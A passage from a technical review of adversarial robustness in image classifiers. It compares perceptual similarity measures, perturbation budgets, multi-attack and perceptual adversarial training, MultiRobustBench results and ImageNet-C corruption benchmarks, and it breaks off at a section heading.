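If the measure overestimates an invisible change, the benchmark's budget merely excludes that change. Underestimating a visible change is more serious, because the budget then includes it and the classifier may be penalised unfairly for failing on it. The best check on this second error is to show the attacked images to people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

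### Newer measures and their robustness

Several groups have tried to make similarity measures harder to fool. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim. They proved that changing one of the two images by δ changes the measured distance by at most $\|\delta\|_2$.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) took CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and trained its image encoder further on L-infinity attacks at 4/255. They then compared several measures of image similarity on two datasets in which people had chosen which of two images was more like a reference image. A measure's score is how often it picks the same image as people did, so guessing would give 50%. The attack used to test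 the measures changes the reference image by up to 4/255.

| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, but it raised the accuracy of one CLIP network on NIGHTS from 87.2% to 92.3% before any training on human judgements. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people.

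The BAPPS results are more relevant to budgets than the NIGHTS results because BAPPS compares small patches of a photograph with damaged versions of the same patch, which is much closer to comparing an image with its attacked copy. NIGHTS compares pictures that differ in things like pose or the number of objects. On BAPPS, even the best measure scores well below chance when attacked. Using pixel limits to train and test a measure that is supposed to replace them is also somewhat circular.

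### Small changes that alter the label

A budget meant to preserve an image's label fails if any image within it belongs to a different class. The L-infinity norm once seemed the safest way to avoid this. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that the L2 norm can put a digit closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. In its example, a 7 and a 9 from MNIST are only 3.21 apart in L2, while changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 moves it 8.4.

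Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on 399 people in three studies, one for each norm, including L0, which counts how many pixels change. In each study, one group labelled original images, another labelled images altered to fool a network, and a third labelled images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people.

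| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | about 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns show that people's accuracy depends heavily on how an attacker arranges a change of a given size. However, the changes were large, since an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench budget and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might not fool people. But the later human study at 8/255 found that AutoAttack had spoiled about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images.

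Shifting or rotating an image slightly exceeds these limits without making it look different, so Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Older similarity measures don't solve the problem either. SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, gave a higher score to two portraits with different people's faces (0.95 out of 1) than to one portrait and a noisy copy of it (0.87).

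### When a robust model is wrong

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack by looking for changes within the budget that alter what people see but not the model's answer. Given an MNIST digit, their program searched for a similar image of a different digit, shifted or rotated that image slightly to bring it closer to the original, and then changed the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One researcher also edited digits by hand under the same limits.

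Forty people then labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| L-infinity budget | Made by the program | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate at a budget of 0.4. On the program's images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. It agreed with the human labels on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof was correct, but its accuracy figure depends on the original label staying right for every image within the budget.

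An excessive budget therefore makes a test unfair and also rewards a model for ignoring real changes. On the digits that the program had successfully changed at 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. Networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended one.

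The experiments used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues also give an example from ImageNet photographs, in which an L2 change of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. The largest L2 budget in the 2019 edition of ImageNet-UA is 18.8, so it probably allows some changes of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

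### Why no distance measure can settle the label

Under a perfect distance measure, two images with the same label would always be closer together than two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With the measure, anyone could label every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest example's label.

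A benchmark only needs every image within the budget to keep its label, even if the budget leaves out many harmless changes. The safe limit varies from image to image, though, because a small object is easier to cover than a large one. A single budget for a whole dataset will therefore be too large for some images unless it is small enough for the most fragile one. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a limit for each image, but for a large dataset this would require a reliable automatic method or many human judgements.

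### Which criterion each benchmark uses

| Benchmark or attack | Criterion | Basis for the budget |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | people keep the label | limits from earlier papers |
| ReColorAdv | people can't see the change | its designers' judgement |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests | people can't see the change | same-or-different answers |
| ImageNet-UA, 2019 | models find the attacks equally hard | accuracy of networks trained on each attack |
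| ImageNet-UA, 2023 | people keep the label | human labels at the medium budgets |

The original StAdv attack doesn't fit any row because it has no hard budget, and participants in its human study judged which image looked more realistic. Laidlaw and Feizi make ReColorAdv's aim clear when they criticise earlier colour attacks as "often not realistic and/or not imperceptible".

RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 budgets may both keep the label for most images, but they aren't equally visible as measured by LPIPS. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* gives an LPIPS of 0.0085 for AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit and 0.0010 with an L2 limit. These limits appear to be the standard ones, because the signal-to-noise ratios in the same table correspond to an L2 change of 0.5 and an average L-infinity change of about 7 levels per value. The difference in visibility probably explains much of the gap between the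 L2 and L-infinity scores on RobustBench, since L2 attacks were harder to resist at similar visibility.

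## Whether robustness to one family carries over to another

Developers usually train a robust network on one perturbation family, but an attacker can choose any family. To measure how much protection carries over, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of five attacks and tested every network on all five. They used ImageNet-100 and the medium budgets from their viewing study, at which all the attacks except ReColorAdv produce similarly visible changes.

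| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| StAdv | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

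L-infinity training protects well against L-infinity attacks and fairly well against ReColorAdv, which also tends to change many pixel values at once. It gives almost no protection against L2 attacks. If the L2 budget of 4.71 were spread evenly over the image, each value would change by only about 3 levels, less than the 4 levels the network trained on. The L2 attack probably succeeds by changing fewer values by larger amounts than L-infinity training allows.

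L2 training carries over best to other attacks. The network does better under L-infinity and JPEG attacks than under the L2 attack it trained on. This may be because an L2 attacker can concentrate a change or spread it out, so the network learns to handle both. Its weakest result is 22.8%, under StAdv.

Training on StAdv or ReColorAdv protects a network against that attack but gives little protection against others. The StAdv-trained network scores 2.9% under ReColorAdv, hardly more than a network with no adversarial training. This is consistent with how narrow the two families are. StAdv only moves existing content, and ReColorAdv changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way, so a network trained on either does not learn to ignore noise that differs from pixel to pixel.

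The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, but the gap between the two pixel-based families is smaller. An L-infinity-trained network scored 19.2% under L2 attacks at 1.0, and an L2-trained network scored 39.5% under L-infinity attacks at 8/255.

### Why union accuracy falls below the mean

Union accuracy, the share of images that withstand every attack, depends on whether different attacks fool the network on the same images. A mean does not show this. Take two invented classifiers, five images and four attacks:

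| Image | Attacks that fool classifier A | Attacks that fool classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L-infinity, L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv | L-infinity |
| 2 | none | L2 |
| 3 | none | StAdv |
| 4 | none | ReColorAdv |
| 5 | none | none |

Each attack fools each classifier on one image out of five, so both have a mean accuracy of 80%. Classifier A's union accuracy is also 80%, because all four attacks fool it on the same image. Classifier B's is 20%, because each attack fools it on a different image, so an attacker who can choose among the four will fool it on every image but the last.

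Here are the means and unions for the ImageNet-100 networks:

| Trained on | Mean of the five attacks | Lowest single score | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 22.5% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 39.5% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| JPEG | 22.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| StAdv | 15.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 13.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The L2-trained network's union accuracy is 10.5 points below its accuracy under StAdv, so more than a tenth of the images withstand StAdv but fail under another attack. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the images vulnerable to L2 attacks only partly overlap with those vulnerable to StAdv.

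### Larger training budgets

Training on stronger versions of the same attack is one possible remedy. In the 2019 edition of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues measured how this affects mUAR, the overall score relative to specialised networks. The UAR column gives the same kind of score for L-infinity attacks alone.

| L-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR for L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
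| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness to unforeseen attacks rises along with robustness to L-infinity attacks up to 4/255. It falls beyond 8/255, even though L-infinity robustness continues to rise until 16/255. A developer who tested only L-infinity robustness would therefore choose a network that does worse against unforeseen attacks.

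L2 training reached a higher peak mUAR of 50.7 at a budget of 9.41 on the 0-to-1 scale, and scored 50.5 at twice that budget. It improved robustness to every unforeseen attack except Fog. Even at its peak, the network achieved only about half the accuracy of the specialised networks.

Whether robustness appears to carry over also depends on the size of the test budget. A network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist the Elastic attack well at small budgets, but its accuracy collapsed at large ones.

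### Training on several attacks at once

A more direct remedy is to include several attacks in training. There are three common ways to combine them:

- With random selection, the program picks one attack for each batch of images.
- With the average loss, it runs every attack on each image and trains on the mean of the losses.
- With the maximum loss, it runs every attack on each image and trains on the most harmful result.

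Suppose three attacks on one image produce losses of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2. The average method trains on their mean, 1.2, and the maximum method trains on the largest, 2.2. Random selection trains on one of the three, chosen at random. Tramèr and Boneh proposed the average and maximum methods in 2019. In the same year, Maini and colleagues introduced a variant that chooses among the attacks at every gradient step instead of once per image.

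Running every attack multiplies the training time by roughly the number of attacks, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared all three methods only on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
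| Maximum loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

The maximum loss gives the best union accuracy because it trains the model on whichever attack currently has the highest loss. Compared with the average loss, it doubles accuracy under StAdv but lowers it by 14 points under L-infinity and 9 under L2.

Random selection reached a union accuracy of only 0.9% on ImageNet-100 here. But in the 2025 study *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries*, Dai and colleagues trained on the same four families and got union accuracies of 30.76% with random selection, 30.39% with the average loss and 37.44% with the maximum loss. Their tests were easier, with half the L2 budget and only 20 steps of StAdv, and they used a different network. The results of both studies favour the maximum loss, but they differ on whether random selection works at all.

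Adding attacks to training does not always help. Kang and colleagues trained on L-infinity and L2 together using the maximum loss, which took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L-infinity with L1 was worse than training on L1 alone. At one pair of budgets, the network trained on L1 alone had a UAR of 81 under L1 and 54 under L-infinity, and joint training lowered these to 72 and 51. A network trained on L-infinity alone at that budget scored 72.1 under L-infinity, so joint training did worse than each specialised network on its own attack. This may be because the training process failed, rather than because the two kinds of robustness conflict.

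### Perceptual adversarial training

A classifier trained on a list of attacks may not be robust to attacks outside that list. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) instead applies ordinary adversarial training to one broad set of perturbations, bounded by LPIPS distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues search the set with Fast-LPA, a shortened version of their Lagrangian attack that does not try several penalty weights or project the final image back into the set. Some training images therefore exceed the budget, which would be unacceptable in a test but does little harm in training. PAT measures LPIPS distance with either a fixed AlexNet or, in the self-bounded version, the network being trained, in which case the distance measure changes as the network learns.

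Using LPIPS to define the allowed perturbations makes it practical to train a network against a broad set of them. The five attacks have similar LPIPS distances from the original image, so a moderate limit can cover most of them. Their L2 distances vary widely, so an L2 limit large enough to include small warps would also allow extreme pixel changes, and a network could not learn to resist them all.

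| Dataset | PAT version | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | not tested | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | not tested | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

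On ImageNet-100, PAT raises the best union accuracy from 12.3% to 32.5%, although it does not train on any of the five attacks. Most of the improvement over L2 training comes from higher accuracy under StAdv and ReColorAdv. PAT is slightly less accurate than L2 training under L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the self-bounded version was only half a point ahead of training with the maximum loss, but took about a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version has a larger lead, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower than that of maximum-loss training. Manifold regularization does not train on attacked images and encourages similar internal activations for nearby images. It reached a union accuracy of 21.2%, with a similarly low clean accuracy of 72.1%.

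On CIFAR-10, networks trained directly on StAdv and ReColorAdv at the test budgets scored 53.9% and 65.0% under those attacks. The AlexNet version of PAT did better under both, but the StAdv and ReColorAdv networks described earlier that trained at twice the test budgets did better than PAT.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report that PAT raises mean accuracy on unseen attacks by around 15 points, from 31.5% for L2 training to 46.4%. The two means appear to cover different attacks. The 31.5% can be reproduced only by including the L2-trained network's 0.5% accuracy under LPA, whereas PAT's mean excludes LPA because PAT trained on a version of it. On the four attacks that neither network used in training, the means are 39.2% for L2 training and 48.6% for PAT, a difference of about 9 points.

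Networks are also hard to defend against the broad set. LPA lowers the self-bounded network's accuracy to 2.4% on ImageNet-100, and no network in the CIFAR-10 comparison exceeds 9.8% under LPA. PAT protects much better against the five narrower families than against the broad set it was designed for.

ImageNet-UA gives a less favourable picture of PAT. Kaufmann and colleagues measured UA2, the mean accuracy over the suite's eight core attacks, for several ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100:

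| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity at 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 at 18.8 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variation regularization | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT leads the L2-trained network by only 1.2 points here, but it also has better clean accuracy. The paper's main text gives the baseline for PAT as 22.6%, while its table gives 25.0%. UA2 is a mean, so a network does not score higher when its failures under different attacks fall on the same images. It also excludes ReColorAdv.

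### Penalising changes in the logits

Variation regularization, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, adds a penalty to the training loss. For each image, it searches the training attack's perturbation set for the two versions whose logits differ most:

$$R_{\text{VR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x',\,x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the network's list of logits and $m$ is the number of images. The penalty applies even when the network labels both versions correctly, so training favours consistent outputs throughout the set.

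In their 2025 work, Dai and colleagues use a simpler penalty, adversarial L2 regularization (ALR), which measures the greatest distance from the original image's logits:

$$R_{\text{ALR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x_i)\|_2$$

Suppose an image has logits (4, 1), and the attack can move them to (3, 2) or (5, 0). Each is 1.41 from the original, and they are 2.83 from each other. If these are the most extreme versions, ALR is 1.41 and variation regularization is 2.83. In general, variation regularization is between one and two times ALR.

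A bound on the difference in loss between two attacks motivates the penalty. Let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the greatest distances that the two attacks can move the logits of image $x$. With high probability,

$$L_1 - L_2 \le M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\right) + D$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses under the two attacks, $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $D$ is a sampling term that shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, the losses must be similar. But training can directly reduce only the distance for the known attack. The distance for an unforeseen attack may stay large, so the bound does not guarantee that robustness carries over.

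In the experiments, robustness to one family of attacks often carries over to another to some extent. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on L2 attacks at 0.5. The last two columns cover L2, L-infinity, StAdv, ReColorAdv and the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks.

| Penalty | Clean | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Mean of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
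| Variation regularization | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 48.99% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| ALR | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 51.04% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| Random uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 60.22% | 49.16% | 6.23% |

Noise regularization penalises the change in logits under random noise instead of searching for the worst change. It takes less compute and improves robustness most against StAdv and ReColorAdv, but lowers accuracy under the L2 attack by 3 points. For an L-infinity-trained network, it reduced accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 50.98% to 40.59%.

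A stronger ALR penalty had a much larger effect in a separate experiment. StAdv accuracy rose from 2.08% to 48.23%, and union accuracy over L2, L-infinity, StAdv and ReColorAdv rose from 1.24% to 31.27%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and the network still trained only on L2 attacks. But the StAdv and ReColorAdv tests used 20 steps, and a penalty that keeps logits close together could weaken the gradients those attacks follow. L-infinity accuracy, measured with the full AutoAttack, rose from 28.41% to 34.00%, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

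### PixMix and learned noise

PixMix is an augmentation method that blends training images with fractals and other intricate patterns. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with TRADES training on L-infinity attacks and measured UA2 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity at 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity at 4/255 with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
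| L-infinity at 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L-infinity at 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix improved both clean accuracy and UA2 at each training budget, whereas most other methods improve one but lower the other. Augmentation also helped in the 2019 edition, where AugMix raised the mUAR of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial training. AugMix mixes simple random alterations of a training image.

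Meta Noise Generation (MNG) uses a second network that learns which noise to add to the training images. Madaan and colleagues developed it to make classifiers robust to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. Kaufmann and colleagues found that this robustness carried over to the core attacks, with a UA2 of 51.1% and a clean accuracy of 88.9% on CIFAR-10.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The paper's appendix gives it as 11.3 points, which matches the L-infinity-trained network listed in the table with a UA2 of 39.8%. But the main text calls an L2-trained network with a UA2 of 21.4% the best baseline, which would make the gain almost 30 points. That L2 baseline also looks unusual, because its clean accuracy is 95.5% after training at a budget of 2, whereas another L2-trained network in the paper has 82.3% after training at a budget of only 1.

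MNG's lead would shrink to about 5 points if it were compared with that other network, which has a UA2 of 45.8%. The networks trained with 50 million generated images also match MNG without needing its second network, so more training data may be as useful as a more elaborate choice of noise.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification changes the image before classification instead of training the classifier on attacks. It adds random noise to hide the adversarial pattern, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The procedure does not depend on the type of attack, so researchers have tested the same defence against StAdv's spatial warps as well as pixel perturbations. Warps should be harder to remove, because they can move whole edges that remain visible through the added noise.

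Scores for purification depend heavily on the quality of the attack. The added noise differs on every run, so the gradient from a single run may be misleading, and computing the gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Early tests approximated the gradient. Later tests computed it more accurately and averaged it over many runs, which lowered the robust accuracy first reported. The early scores, including those for StAdv, are therefore weak evidence that purification works across families.

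### MultiRobustBench

The *MultiRobustBench* leaderboard excludes defences with random outputs, such as purification, because most of its attacks need reliable gradients. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 2,880 evaluations. The types are L1, L2, L-infinity, StAdv, ReColorAdv, Elastic, two JPEG attacks and a combination of the two LPIPS attacks.

The main metric is the competitiveness ratio. For one attack $P$, it divides the model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained directly on the attack:

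$$\text{CR}(P) = 100 \times \frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

For example, if a model scores 40% where the specialised network scores 50%, the ratio is 80. If it scores 3% where another specialised network scores 60%, the ratio is 5. The average for these two attacks is 42.5, and the worst case is 5. The leaderboard ranks models separately by their average and worst ratios over all 180 combinations of type and strength:

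| Ranking | Model | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | MNG with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | L2 training with 1 million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | MNG | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | PAT with variation regularization | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | PAT | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularization | 72.14% | 2.47 |

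In the worst case, every model is less accurate than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. A ratio of 3.30 implies an accuracy of at most 3.3% on some attack. The worst-case ratio is also more lenient than union accuracy, because it uses the lowest score on any single attack, while union accuracy lets the attacker choose a different attack for each image.

The three models with the best worst-case robustness rank fourth to sixth by average robustness and have the lowest clean accuracies of the 16. All 16 models remain weak against spatial attacks, since none has an average ratio above 38.48 for Elastic or 50.35 for StAdv.

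The stability constant measures whether accuracy falls sharply between attacks of similar difficulty. It compares each attack known to the developer with every test attack whose difficulty differs by at most 3 percentage points, and takes the largest value of

$$\frac{|\text{acc}(P_1) - \text{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)|}$$

where $s(P)$ is the error of the specialised ResNet-18. If two attacks have difficulties of 40% and 42%, and a model scores 60% and 45% on them, the value is 15/2, or 7.5. Lower is better.

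The stability constant is fragile because its denominator can be almost zero. If the difficulties were 40.00% and 40.01%, the same 15-point drop would give a constant of 1,500. This probably explains why PAT's constant is 5,823 and the leading MNG model's is 1,901. Manifold regularization has a constant of only 1.75, but it trains on no attacks, so there are far fewer pairs to compare.

Dai and colleagues also varied the network and its training data for PAT. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 usually had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because larger networks adapt too closely to the training attack. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but hardly changed the worst-case ratio. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, mainly because of the Elastic attack. Methods that improve results on a single-attack leaderboard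 can therefore fail to improve robustness to the worst of several attacks.

### Updating a network when new attacks appear

All these defences are meant to prepare a network for attacks before deployment. Dai and colleagues instead studied how to update a network as developers discover new attacks. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they first trained a network on L2 attacks for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then introduced StAdv, L-infinity and ReColorAdv attacks one at a time, training for 10 more epochs after each.

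Training only on the newest attack made the network lose much of its robustness to earlier attacks. Accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45% after training on StAdv, and accuracy under StAdv then fell from 54.5% to 11.17% after training on L-infinity. Using ALR throughout reduced these losses to 7.62 and 14.17 percentage points.

Returning to earlier attacks during each update also helped. One method, from Croce and Hein, picks an attack for each batch with a probability proportional to the network's recent error on that attack. If the errors are 30% and 60%, it picks the second attack twice as often. This method and ALR together produced the continual network in the next table. The other three networks were trained from scratch on all four attacks.

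| Method | Clean | Mean of four attacks | Union | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | 84.3% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 hours |
| Average loss | 87.77% | 54.5% | 30.39% | 51.55 hours |
| Random selection | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 hours |
| Continual training with ALR | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 hours |

Continual training gave the highest mean accuracy, while the maximum loss gave the best union accuracy. Random selection took half the total time of continual training, but a developer would have to repeat it from scratch for every new attack. Initial training accounted for 17 of the 26.86 hours of continual training, and each later update took only about 3 hours.

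In tests on 144 pairs of initial and new attacks, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet, applying the ALR penalty during updates usually improved union accuracy, by up to 8.66 points. Random noise regularization often reduced union accuracy during updates, even though it had helped in initial training.

On CIFAR-100 and the ten-class ImageNet subset, training from scratch did better than continual updates. The initial attack also affected the final result. Dai and colleagues leave open how a developer who already knows several attacks should choose the first one.

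## What the families show about natural distribution shift

A deployed classifier receives images that differ from its training images even when nobody is attacking it. For example, the light may be dim, snow may be falling, or a new camera may compress its files more heavily. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish this problem from adversarial robustness. For natural damage, they measure average accuracy over corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$:

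$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

Average accuracy over a set of perturbations can't be lower than robust accuracy over the same set, which counts only the worst case for each image, but it can be far higher. Suppose snow can fall in 1,000 patterns, and network A mislabels every image under exactly one of them. Its average accuracy is 99.9%, but its robust accuracy is 0%. Network B is unaffected by snow but recognises only 60% of images, so it scores 60% on both measures. A is the better choice for bad weather unless an attacker controls the snow, in which case B is better.

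### ImageNet-C and mCE

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced, applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

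Most of the corruptions have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, for example, and motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly. Every network is tested on the same corrupted images, rather than on images optimised to fool it. Developers should not train their networks on the corruptions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. The corruption error for one type $c$ is

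$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. The mean over the 15 types is the mCE, and lower is better. A second measure, relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Here is an invented example for fog:

| | Clean error | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | Sum | Sum after subtracting clean error |
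|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45% | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 350 | 125 |
| New network | 25% | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 250 | 125 |

The new network's corruption error is 100 × 250/350, or about 71, but its relative corruption error is 100. It makes fewer mistakes in fog only because it is more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. A ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but by the relative measure ResNets were no better than AlexNet.

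### Test sets of new images

Other datasets contain new images instead of damaged copies:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process, and according to *AugMax* (2021), the small differences that remain cause a large drop in accuracy.
- ImageNet-R, which *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses to study shifts, contains stylised versions of ImageNet objects.
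- ObjectNet has photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A has unaltered photographs that common networks get wrong.

### UA2 and mCE on the same networks

Kaufmann and colleagues tested six ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C and their own eight core attacks. They ran the attacks with random settings and again with the usual gradient search; the gradient search results give UA2. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through altered image-processing networks, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

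| Training | mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy with random settings | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2 at 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L-infinity at 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

L2 training gives the highest UA2 and the worst mCE. DeepAugment gives the best mCE and barely changes UA2. With random settings, the attacks rank the networks almost as ImageNet-C does, and only two neighbouring pairs swap places. (The table's caption in the paper says that mCE correlates with the optimised attacks, but the text and the numbers show the opposite.)

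Both accuracy columns use the same eight distortions, so the type of distortion can't explain the difference. Several of the suite's attacks, including Snow, Pixel and JPEG, were even inspired by ImageNet-C. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the search turns an average-case measure into a worst-case one. Augmentation makes failures rarer among typical snowflakes or polygons, but a gradient search can usually still find the one failure per image it needs.

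Much of the adversarially trained networks' poor mCE comes from their loss of clean accuracy. The L2-trained network has almost the same clean error as AlexNet (43.9% against 43.5%), but its mCE is 89.0 compared with AlexNet's 100. It loses less accuracy to corruption than AlexNet, and would probably beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by the relative measure. In the random-settings column, it also keeps more of its clean accuracy than the ordinary network, 77% against 73%. Total errors still matter to someone choosing a network, though, and the L2-trained network makes more of them than the ordinary one on both clean and corrupted images.

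### Which corruptions adversarial training helps with

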